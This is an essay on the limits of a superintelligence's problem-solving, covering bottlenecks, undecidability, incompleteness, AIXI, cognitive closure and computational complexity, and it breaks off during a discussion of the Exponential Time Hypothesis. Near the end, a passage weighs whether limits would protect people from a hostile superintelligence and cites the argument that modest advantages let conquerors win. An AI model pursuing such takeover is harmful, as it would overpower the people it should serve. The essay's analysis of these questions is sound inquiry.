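# The limits of problem-solving for a superintelligence, and the bottlenecks that would remain

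## The claim and its parts

A superintelligence is a machine system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The bar is high. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, have in mind a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. ("ASI" abbreviates artificial superintelligence. "AGI", artificial general intelligence, is their term for a machine about as capable as a median person.)

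If superintelligent machines arrived, human thinking would no longer hold back science, production or policy. A common reply is that something else soon would, because problem-solving has limits and the world has other bottlenecks. The issue is no longer remote. In 2026 an AI model disproved a mathematical conjecture that had stood for 87 years, yet the economist Noah Smith remarked in the newsletter Noahpinion that people still lived much the same lives and productivity growth was only decent. Smith reports two explanations. One is that governance and other frictions get in the way, and the more radical one is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

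Suppose a bakery's only oven can bake forty loaves an hour, but its disorganised owner gets only thirty out of it. The owner hires a manager with great problem-solving ability, which is the range of problems an agent can solve with given time, computation, data and materials. The manager runs the batches in a better order and has the dough ready when the oven is free, which raises output to forty. Better scheduling can't raise it further, because the oven is now the bottleneck, the input or step whose scarcity limits the result, so that adding more of the others helps little. A second oven would raise output until the flour ran short or everyone in the street had enough bread. The manager might also find a workaround, a way to reach the underlying aim without taking the blocked step, such as selling flatbreads cooked in a pan.

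### Three meanings of "finite"

The statement that problem-solving is finite can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

The claim can mean that some problems are never solved. Certain classes of yes-or-no questions in mathematics are undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that in chaotic systems the unavoidable uncertainty at the scale of atoms grows until it affects large-scale motion, so even arbitrarily high intelligence could not foresee some important events. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that an optimal reasoner can still lose an unbalanced game. In Nim, where players take turns removing counters from piles, a player in a losing position will be beaten by any opponent who knows the winning rule.

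It can also mean that solving a problem takes more resources than are available. Every chess position has a best move, and a simple procedure could find it by searching all the continuations. Genewein and colleagues point out that this search is too large for even very advanced computers. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it can be solved in principle but the resources required grow too fast with the problem's size.

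The claim can also mean that good solutions change the world only as fast as other inputs allow, even when the thinking is already finished. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a cancer cure. Experiments on cells and animals are limited by the speed of biological processes, and many must be done in sequence because each builds on the last, so the whole project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot shorten.

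Unlimited computing power would remove only one of the three limits. It would make perfect chess possible, but undecidable questions would remain undecidable and cell cultures would grow no faster. A theorem about undecidability is therefore no reason to expect slow factories, nor do slow clinical trials show that biology contains insoluble problems.

### The argument, premise by premise

The general case for lasting limits needs only three premises, and they are hard to reject.

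Every physical agent has finite resources, which *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) describes as three bounds: finite memory, a finite rate of computation, and a finite channel between the agent and its surroundings. An agent without these bounds would need infinite energy and infinite extent. No agent can therefore hold a one-to-one copy of the world. It has to work with a compressed model that leaves things out. *The Power of Intelligence* observes that anything physically impossible for a system with arbitrarily large memory and computing power is also impossible for any weaker system.

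Both sceptics and believers in an intelligence explosion accept that results depend on inputs besides thinking. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer who coined "thinkism" for the contrary belief, is one of the sceptics. Another AI sceptic, the researcher François Chollet, accused believers of imagining a brain in a jar. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that no major technical voice he knew of had claimed that problem-solving could proceed independently of its environment. He disagreed with Chollet about how limiting this dependence is. An agent can depend on its surroundings and still get a great deal done in most of them, because some systems work well across a very wide range of environments. The human brain, for example, functions on the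 Moon, though natural selection never prepared it for that.

When one constraint on output is removed, another limits it. Amodei borrows this idea from economics and gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring pilots. He proposes applying the same reasoning to intelligence by asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a given result improves when more intelligence is applied and all else stays the same. Jones (2025) has since turned the concept into a formal model of research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. The premise is strongest where inputs cannot replace one another. If a baker can use a pan instead of an oven, a shortage of ovens limits production less, though something still limits the number of loaves as long as that number is finite.

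These premises imply that limits remain however intelligent the agent is. The argument is sound, but it shows only that limits exist. It contains no quantities, so it cannot establish any.

### What does not follow

Many people nonetheless use the general fact that growth ends to estimate where AI will level off. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* starts by observing that all growth in nature eventually flattens, and concedes that a limit would be no comfort if AI reached it only after using up the universe's resources. It then predicts that the flattening will come at about the human level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". That prediction needs separate support, because the fact that growth ends doesn't show where it will end.

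Ord's mathematics makes the gap visible. Let A be an AI system's capability and K the ceiling. The standard equation for growth that levels off is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. When A is a thousandth of K, the growth rate is 99.9 per cent of k. When A is a millionth of K, it is 99.9999 per cent of k. Two systems, one with a thousand times more room above it than the other, would grow at practically the same pace, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. Only near the ceiling does the curve bend. Ord accordingly allows for a plateau many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

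There is also a positive case against AI progress stopping near the human level, which Genewein and colleagues call unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems. They multiply three yearly growth factors from recent trends (1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for investment, 3 for better algorithms) and get roughly a tenfold yearly rise in effective computing power. After ten years at that rate, one could run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy running today, which is more than the number of people alive. Even if each copy were no better than a person, together they might be far better than any human organisation. But investment may not keep growing that fast, and it is unclear how much near-identical systems gain by working together.

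The serious case for a limit near the human level adds a premise about intelligence itself. Chollet, in posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimum. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which is possible only until the ball is round. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also quoted there, make a claim that is easier to test. They say that in many tasks, such as forecasting elections, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and trained people already perform close to the best possible. That may well be right for elections, but it does not hold for every task. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for chess, where machines went far past people. Chollet grants that machines would have more speed and memory than a brain, though he thinks people can get much of this from external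 tools.

Smith takes the possibility of such a ceiling seriously but still expects large gains, none of which requires a machine much cleverer than a clever person. Data centres can add cognitive workers without depending on birth rates. Machines could also gather know-how that no single person holds. For example, staff at the optics firm Zeiss could not write down how they make their mirrors so well. There may also be regularities in nature that a machine could exploit even though they are too diffuse for a human mind to grasp.

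The premises also do not establish that the limits are far away, or when they would be reached. Ord notes that progress might stall early because of some weakness in the AI system that began it. A ceiling on capability differs from a cap on how fast capability grows, and Ord thinks the cap is likely to take effect first. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, but developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Even if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth can continue for a long while, and quickly by human standards, before it reaches any ceiling.

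### Two inventories of limits

Two lists, which overlap only in part, are especially useful for specifying the limits. Amodei named five factors that would limit intelligence or complement it. He wanted a middle position, because he found it implausible either that superior intelligence would transform the world within days or that it would add very little. Genewein and colleagues compiled a table of six fundamental limitations to show that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

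| What stands in the way | Amodei | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Processes that run at their own pace | Speed of the outside world | Real time; physical manipulation |
| Missing or imprecise facts | Need for data | Ignorance, observability and controllability |
| Chaotic or tangled systems | Intrinsic complexity | No row of its own; touched on under real time and ignorance |
| Physics | Physical laws | Fundamental physics; physical manipulation |
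| Law, habit and government | Constraints from humans | No row |
| The cost of computation | No separate factor | Complexity theory |
| Questions that no procedure settles | No factor | Logic |

Most of the mismatch comes from the questions behind the lists. Amodei wanted to know how much could change in the five to ten years after powerful AI appears, and over that span the rules for clinical trials matter a great deal, while Gödel's theorem on unprovable statements hardly matters at all. The DeepMind table covers any superintelligence at any date. A trial regulation has no place in it. (The same report does discuss regulation and public backlash, but as things that might delay the building of a superintelligence.)

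The DeepMind table has no row for conflict between agents, an omission that is harder to explain by the difference in purpose. Two superintelligences that want the same piece of land cannot both have it, however intelligent they are. The report comes close to this point when it notes in passing that cheap AI would lead both attackers and defenders in computer security to use far more of it. The nearest item on Amodei's list is constraints from humans, but these mostly concern what a well-behaved AI system may do among people, rather than obstruction by a rival. Ord mentions only briefly that some prediction problems may be intractable because other agents are involved. Conflict belongs on the list of bottlenecks because it would persist even among agents with all the data and computing power they could use.

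Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to infer from the entries in their table whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

### Necessary and contingent limits

Both inventories mix two kinds of limits. A necessary limit comes from a theorem or a law of physics, and no agent can remove it. A contingent limit depends on present stocks, technology, institutions or choices, and could change. Amodei has this distinction in mind when he writes that constraints that are hard in the short run may become more malleable later. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, or build a larger particle accelerator to collect data that physicists lack. He expects intelligence to increasingly get around all the limiting factors except physical laws over time.

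The headings alone do not show which kind a limit is. Amodei's list of physical laws includes both the speed of light and the number of transistors that fit on a square centimetre of chip before it becomes unreliable. The speed of light is a necessary limit, but the transistor limit depends at least partly on how chips are made. Ord distinguishes the limits of a technology from the limits of physics, noting that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, just as the best possible neural network may fall short of the best possible use of a given amount of computation. Some limits are mixed. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, which is a fact about present stocks, but the speed of light would make reaching more of them very slow.

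Contingent limits can last a long time. Regulation and public fear, two of Amodei's examples, have held back nuclear power for decades, though no physical law required it. A necessary limit may matter very little in practice, because it applies to a task exactly as stated. No computer will play provably perfect chess, yet programs play superbly with a tiny fraction of the computation that perfection would take. Most proven limits on computation concern the hardest input of a given size and give little information about the inputs that people care about. Genewein and colleagues argue that showing a superintelligence could not do some useful thing would also require a proof that good approximations are out of reach, and theory has much less to offer there. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find one and run it.

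## Whether some problems are closed to every mind

Any agent's problem-solving ability is finite at any given time, though it might be able to keep growing forever. Even if it did, the agent might never be able to solve a particular problem.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), describes an AI system that improves itself infinitely often, with each gain half the size of the one before. If its ability starts at 1 on some scale and grows by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, it approaches 2 but never passes it. Roman Yampolskiy's reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), points out that shrinking gains need not add up to a finite total. If the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the system's ability is still finite at every step but eventually passes any given number, so diminishing returns alone don't impose a ceiling. This growth is slow. The total passes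 2 at the third gain, but passes 10 only after more than twelve thousand gains.

Suppose problems are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an agent solves number 2 this year, number 4 next year, number 6 the year after, and so on in this pattern. The number of problems it solves will grow without limit, but it will never solve number 3. Whether ability has an upper limit is therefore a separate question from whether some problems can never be solved. The famous theorems of logic bear mainly on the second question.

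### What the halting problem rules out

Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to decide, given any program and its input, which of the two will happen. Running the program is only half a method. If it stops, the question is settled, but if it is still going after a year, it might stop tomorrow. Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed that no method can do the whole job. A later version of the proof, due to Christopher Strachey, is short:

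1. Suppose that someone has written a checker, which takes the text of any program and always gives the right verdict, "halts" or "runs for ever", in a finite time.
2. Write a new program, Contrary, which runs the checker on Contrary's own text. If the verdict is "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs for ever", Contrary stops at once.
3. Whichever verdict the checker gives about Contrary is therefore wrong.
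4. So the checker in step 1 cannot exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how the checker works or how clever its designer was, so it applies to any checker a superintelligence could write. It also applies to the superintelligence itself, if that is a program running on a computer.

But the theorem rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't show that any particular program is beyond analysis. Automatic tools have proved that certain device-driver routines in Windows always finish. Programmers who need reliable software can also work around the halting problem by writing in restricted languages, in which it is easy to prove that a program will stop. Rice's theorem of 1951 extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, including whether they are free of errors, but it too rules out only a procedure that works in every case.

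The Busy Beaver numbers give an idea of how far case-by-case work can go. They are defined using Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a small table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n internal states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape and halts at all. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) explains that anyone who knows BB(n) can settle the halting question for every such machine, because one that is still running after BB(n) + 1 steps will never halt. Since no program can settle that question for every n, no program can compute BB(n) for every n either, and the numbers grow faster than any sequence a program can produce.

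Some individual values can still be determined. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that BB(5) is 47,176,870, the first new value in over forty years. The proof enumerates 181,385,789 five-state machines and determines whether each one halts, and proof-checking software has verified the whole argument. Each further value may need new ideas, and some may never be found, but Turing's theorem does not identify a value at which the work must stop.

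The theorem also does not strictly apply to real machines, because it assumes unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A computer with finite memory and no outside input must either halt or return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats itself forever. An observer with enough memory and time could therefore always work out which will happen. For actual computers, the obstacle is the memory and time required rather than logic, since a memory of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible configurations, a number about 300,000 digits long.

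### Gödel's theorem and stronger axioms

Mathematicians prove things from axioms, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no one can write down enough axioms to settle every question, even about whole numbers. His first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so explicit that a machine could check any supposed proof. If such a system is consistent and can do a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, there are statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

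The halting problem offers one way to see why. Suppose that a formal system proved only truths and could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it runs for ever. A computer could then determine whether any given program halts by listing the system's proofs until it found the one that settled the question. Turing showed that no computer can do this for every program. So there must be some program that runs for ever without the system having a proof that it does.

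According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the theorem is always about what a particular system can derive, and it is a misunderstanding to conclude, as people often do, that some truths cannot be proved at all. Any statement that one system fails to prove is provable in another, if only trivially, because the other system can adopt it as an axiom. Sometimes the stronger system is one that mathematicians already trust. Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers always eventually reach zero, was proved in 1944, but it was not until 1982 that Kirby and Paris showed that the standard axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove it.

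The stronger system is incomplete in its turn, and so is every consistent system that extends it. An agent that kept adopting better axioms could settle more and more questions without end and would never settle them all. (Parts of mathematics escape this. Alfred Tarski showed that Euclidean geometry, suitably stated, is complete, and that a mechanical procedure decides every question in it.)

The main difficulty is knowing which axioms to believe. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of the standard axioms of set theory, and according to the Encyclopedia there is no indication whether it is true, false or neither. A superintelligence might find a compelling reason to adopt an axiom that settles the hypothesis, but if the hypothesis is neither true nor false, there is no answer to discover.

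In a 1951 lecture, Gödel considered whether any problem is unsolvable whatever axioms are used. He concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems" exist. Diophantine problems ask whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. Many are easy to settle; for example, x² + y² = 3 has no such solution. But mathematicians have known since 1970 that no general method works for all of them. Gödel preferred the first alternative, because he thought it would be deeply irrational for human reason to pose questions it could not settle. That is a philosophical hope, and he admitted that his theorems are compatible with both alternatives.

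The philosopher J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose tried to prove that human minds can do things that no machine can. For any consistent machine, they argued, there is a formula that the machine cannot prove but that people can see to be true. Most experts agree that the argument fails, because the formula is true only if the machine is consistent, and people can't always tell whether it is. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't exempt people from the limits it places on machines, and anyone who thinks that the human mind works like a machine must accept his second alternative.

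Nobody, however intelligent, could prove that a particular equation is absolutely unsolvable. If such an equation had a solution, trying whole numbers in turn would eventually find it, so the equation must have none. A proof that the equation is absolutely unsolvable would therefore also prove that it has no solution, which would settle the question.

### A scale of intelligence with a top

Under the definition of undecidability, a procedure fails if it gives even one wrong answer, but an agent in the world can sometimes be wrong and still do very well. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure of intelligence that allows for such errors. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists, summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed that phrase mathematically.

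In their set-up an agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. An environment can be anything from a coin-guessing game to a chess match, as long as a computer program could describe it, chances included. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On this scale the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it can do nothing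 but play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off in the past would beat it.

The agent at the top of the scale is called AIXI. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, works through all the possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it depends on K. No program can compute K in general, since finding the shortest program that produces a given output would require solving the halting problem. Computable algorithms can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for only linear gains. Like Walsh's self-improving system, computable agents can therefore keep improving without ever reaching the upper limit.

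Even AIXI doesn't succeed in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, and the player wins the note by saying "Yes". After a dozen rounds any intelligent player says "Yes" without hesitation, but in the thirteenth round the stranger shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might survive. AIXI is optimal on average over environments, but it can still fail badly in some of them.

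AIXI's score cannot exceed 1 because Legg and Hutter capped the rewards, much as an exam mark cannot exceed 100 per cent. The cap therefore does not prove that intelligence is bounded, or show how much an agent near the top could do. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) makes a similar point with chess. Progress towards perfect play is bounded if perfect play has intelligence I = 1, but the same progress goes to infinity if it is measured by 1/(1 − I). Hutter finds the first scale more natural for chess, but notes that among agents close to AIXI a minute difference in score might decide which of them survives.

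The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Other weights could rank the same agents differently. Genewein and colleagues argue that the weighting follows from first principles, though they acknowledge that the average over all computable worlds may not be what matters in this one.

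Hutter asks where people stand on the scale, which is the question that matters most for forecasts. The ceiling is practically irrelevant if they are near the bottom, but if they are near the top, machines with vast computing power would be cleverer than people and still comprehensible to them. He doubts that people are near-optimal but says he cannot rule it out. Nobody can settle the question by calculating people's score, because the score is incomputable.

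### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

An agent that pursues goals has to predict what its actions will lead to. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked how good a computable predictor could be if it had unlimited time, memory and data. His predictors see a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and guess the next digit. A predictor "learns" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

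No predictor learns every computable sequence, and the proof uses the same trick as Contrary. For any predictor, a program can run it and write down the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every digit wrong. Adding randomness to the guesses doesn't help, because a program can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one down.

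The program that generates this sequence is the predictor plus an instruction to flip its output, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must have a complexity of roughly n bits or more, and Legg also proved that such predictors of about that size exist. Short predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences, such as any random-looking string that repeats forever, but no short predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

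Legg's last theorem shows that any given formal system has a level of complexity beyond which it cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. Legg estimated the threshold at about 1,000 bits for reasonable systems, less than a short paragraph of plain text contains. Powerful predictors exist, but nobody can find them by proving that they work. Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. A superintelligence that wanted to build a better successor would then have to run trials rather than derive the design from theory.

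It is less clear how much this limits an agent in the physical world. In the same paper, Legg shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth digit some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps (for all but the first few digits). Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute therefore require a complex predictor. The short predictor could learn any natural process that stays within such a limit, but it would be hopelessly slow. When time and memory are limited, the obstacle is again the amount of computation required. Legg suggests that a more realistic theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and consider how quickly a predictor learns.

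### Universal explainers and closed minds

None of these theorems settles whether there are facts about the world that a given kind of mind could never understand. Philosophers have argued for both answers.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there are no such facts for human beings. He holds that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by someone with the right knowledge. If a permitted transformation stayed out of reach no matter what anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature. The regularity would have an explanation, and the explanation would be a law of nature or follow from one, so the transformation would be forbidden, which contradicts the assumption that it was permitted.

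Deutsch also thinks that human minds crossed a threshold like one in the history of computing. Early calculating machines each did a few kinds of sum, until designers built machines that could run any program, given enough memory and time. In the same way, he thinks, people became "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that can be created. On this view, a superintelligence could think faster and remember more, but people can add to their own speed and memory, and they could understand any idea that it could.

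The first part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes the right knowledge and leaves out how anyone would get it. Writing out the text of a diary that burned a century ago breaks no law of physics, and anyone who knew the text could do it, but a person who doesn't know it would still need a way to find out what the diary said.

The second part gets some support from the theory of computation. Yampolskiy notes that some experts regard human-level intelligence as special because, according to the Church-Turing thesis, a person with unlimited paper and time can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. But a person can carry out a program without being able to devise or understand it. A clerk could work through a superintelligence's program by hand and have no idea what it was about. Random typing would eventually produce every explanation, so universality is only useful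 if people can find explanations much faster than blind search does. The Church-Turing thesis doesn't guarantee that they can.

The linguist Noam Chomsky takes the other side. In *Reflections on Language* (1975) and other writings, he distinguished problems, which people have some idea how to approach, from mysteries, which remain as obscure as when someone first raised them. His candidates for mysteries include how people freely choose what to say and do. He expects mysteries to exist for a biological reason. He argues that children learn a language from scraps of evidence because their minds are built to consider only certain kinds of grammar. If the capacity for science works in the same way, whatever makes some theories easy to find will put others out of reach. In one of his examples, rats can learn many mazes, but not one in which they must turn right at every prime-numbered fork.

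The philosopher Colin McGinn applied the idea to consciousness in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. McGinn argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that people are closed to it. On his account, human concepts come from introspection and observation, and neither can supply a concept of this property. Introspection acquaints people with consciousness but not with the brain. Observing the brain only turns up more physical facts, which can always be explained without bringing in consciousness.

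For McGinn, a problem is closed only relative to a kind of mind, a point that people on both sides tend to overlook when discussing AI. He supposed that most problems closed to one kind of mind are open to some other. If he is right that humans cannot explain consciousness, a differently built intelligence might find the explanation easily. Cognitive closure is then poor evidence that a superintelligence would be limited, and better evidence that it could solve problems people cannot.

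### Notes, tools and longer lives

Deutsch's view implies that any problem that looks closed should become solvable with better equipment and more time, whereas McGinn and Chomsky's view implies that some should remain closed even then.

A single person checking one machine a minute, without sleep, would need about 345 years to go through the 181 million machines in the proof of BB(5). In practice, no unaided person could complete that proof, but a group of people with computers did. Deutsch's view holds up well where the barrier is memory, speed or lifespan.

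The rat in the prime-number maze is a harder case. More time would presumably not help it, and it can't use a notebook. Yampolskiy is less sure that animals have such fixed limits. He thinks a dog might learn to play decent chess after thousands of years of training, and he points out that nobody has run the experiment. Either way, Chomsky's comparison leaves out a difference between people and rats. People invent notations that let them handle ideas they could not previously hold in mind, which is how they developed the mathematics of prime numbers.

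McGinn's argument implies that a better brain scanner would not help explain consciousness, because it would only deliver more observations of the kind that already fails to help. Whether that is right depends on where concepts come from. Deutsch holds that people guess at them and test the guesses afterwards, so an explanation can reach far beyond anything anyone has perceived. Physics partly supports him, since nobody has ever seen curved spacetime and physicists understand it well. A defender of McGinn can answer that the concept of curved spacetime is still an extension of the concept of ordinary space, and that no such extension leads from neurons to experience. The fact that the problem is unsolved doesn't settle the dispute, because people who are failing to answer a question can't tell from their failure whether it is permanently closed to them or just very hard.

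People know that the maze is closed to rats because people can solve it, and a superintelligence could learn in the same way that a problem is closed to people. If it had a theory that made correct predictions and led to working devices, but no amount of teaching, notation, software or extra years enabled any human being to follow the explanation, that would be good evidence for McGinn and against Deutsch. This has not happened yet. *At the Limits of Computability* notes that recent milestones in AI mathematics have mostly answered questions that people had already formulated. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an AI system, many in a form that proof-checking software can verify. A verified proof that nobody found illuminating would be only a mild version of the case, because people would still understand what it proves.

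### Where an upper limit would lie

Walsh and Yampolskiy agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In 2016, Walsh expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years, but he doubted that runaway growth would follow. One of his reasons is that intelligence may be subject to limits that emerge from complexity itself, in addition to those of physics. He compares them to Dunbar's number, a proposed limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships per person, based on the relation between brain size and group size in primates. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to such a limit, but equally little reason to think that it is far below one.

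Yampolskiy accepts that limits exist but replies that they may be too remote to matter. Undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but superintelligence never required solving them, and there are solvable problems at every level of difficulty. His example of checkers, however, favours Walsh. Researchers have solved the game completely, so no intelligence can play it better than existing programs do. Machines have already reached the ceiling on tasks like that, but it doesn't follow that science or strategy has a ceiling nearby.

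Another argument, which Walsh considered one of his strongest, was that being good at a task is not the same as being good at getting better at it. He observed that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition but had done nothing to improve deep learning. Yampolskiy called this probably the strongest of the objections, but replied that a system superior to people in every field would also be superior in AI research. Later results count against Walsh's observation. Genewein and colleagues list, among the achievements of recent systems, improved circuits for production chips and faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of the work in training a neural network. Machines can clearly contribute to their own improvement, but it is still unknown whether the gains will add up like Walsh's series or like Yampolskiy's.

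In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they argue that this does not imply AI will "conveniently hit a wall close to the human capability range". They point out that human intelligence has plenty of limitations too, and these did not stop people from outclassing chimpanzees.

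Their companion piece, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, roughly estimates that a machine could think ten thousand times faster than a person. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, so the estimate holds even if matching one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. It assumes that someone has the right program, and Walsh would object that a dog thinking ten thousand times faster is still a dog. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on speed alone. Machines could also copy themselves, share experiences and go without sleep, and the quality of their thinking would improve too.

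A limit on problem-solving would protect people from a hostile superintelligence only if it kept the machine's advantage small, and perhaps not even then. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modest advantages in technology and planning have often been decisive, and they cite the Spanish conquistadors. Epidemics and local allies contributed much to those conquests, so the example is less clear than they suggest, but it does show how small an advantage a conqueror may need when other circumstances are favourable. How much power an advantage in thinking would bring is a separate question, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that gains in intelligence may not always translate directly into gains in power.

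## Problems that can be solved only at too great a cost

Given enough time, anyone can answer a question about a finite number of possibilities by checking them all. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, rather than a logical barrier like the one that makes some questions undecidable. That amount depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem.

Suppose a problem has n items. The work grows polynomially if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. It grows exponentially if each additional item multiplies it by a fixed factor; 2^n, for instance, doubles every time. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need these times:

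| Items (n) | n³ steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware hardly helps when the work grows exponentially. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle ten times as many items in the n³ column, but only ten more items in the 2^n column. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that machines have a ten-thousandfold speed advantage over people, which would add only thirteen items. For such a problem, a superintelligence would need a better method than trying every possibility, and for many important problems nobody knows whether a much better one exists.

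### 3-SAT and P versus NP

The standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, describe it as a row of on/off switches with a list of rules, each of which mentions at most three switches. A rule might be "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. (Computer scientists call the switches variables and the rules clauses.)

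Three on-off switches have eight possible settings. Five of these obey both the rule "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and the rule "switch 2 or switch 3 is on": the four with switch 2 on, and the one with switch 2 off and the other two on. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 settings. With 300 there are more settings than atoms in the observable universe, and a search through all of them would run out of energy long before it finished.

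A computer can easily check a proposed setting by going down the list of rules. Problems with this property form the class NP, in which every yes answer has a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example of a problem in NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. An employee of Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Given 300 names, a computer can check the group by looking up 44,850 friendships. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all groups of 300.

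3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that a polynomial-time translation can turn any other problem in NP into a 3-SAT puzzle with the same answer. The problem of the 300 friends is also NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of others, including colouring a map with three colours and finding a short tour through a list of cities (the travelling salesman problem). A polynomial method for any one of them would yield a polynomial method for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

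### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, hard problems might take far fewer than 2^n steps. The function 2^√n, for example, outgrows every polynomial, yet it is only 1,024 when n is 100. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture that would rule out algorithms this fast for 3-SAT. According to their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is some constant c greater than zero for which every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, every ten additional switches would double this minimum. Researchers have derived hundreds of other limits from the hypothesis.

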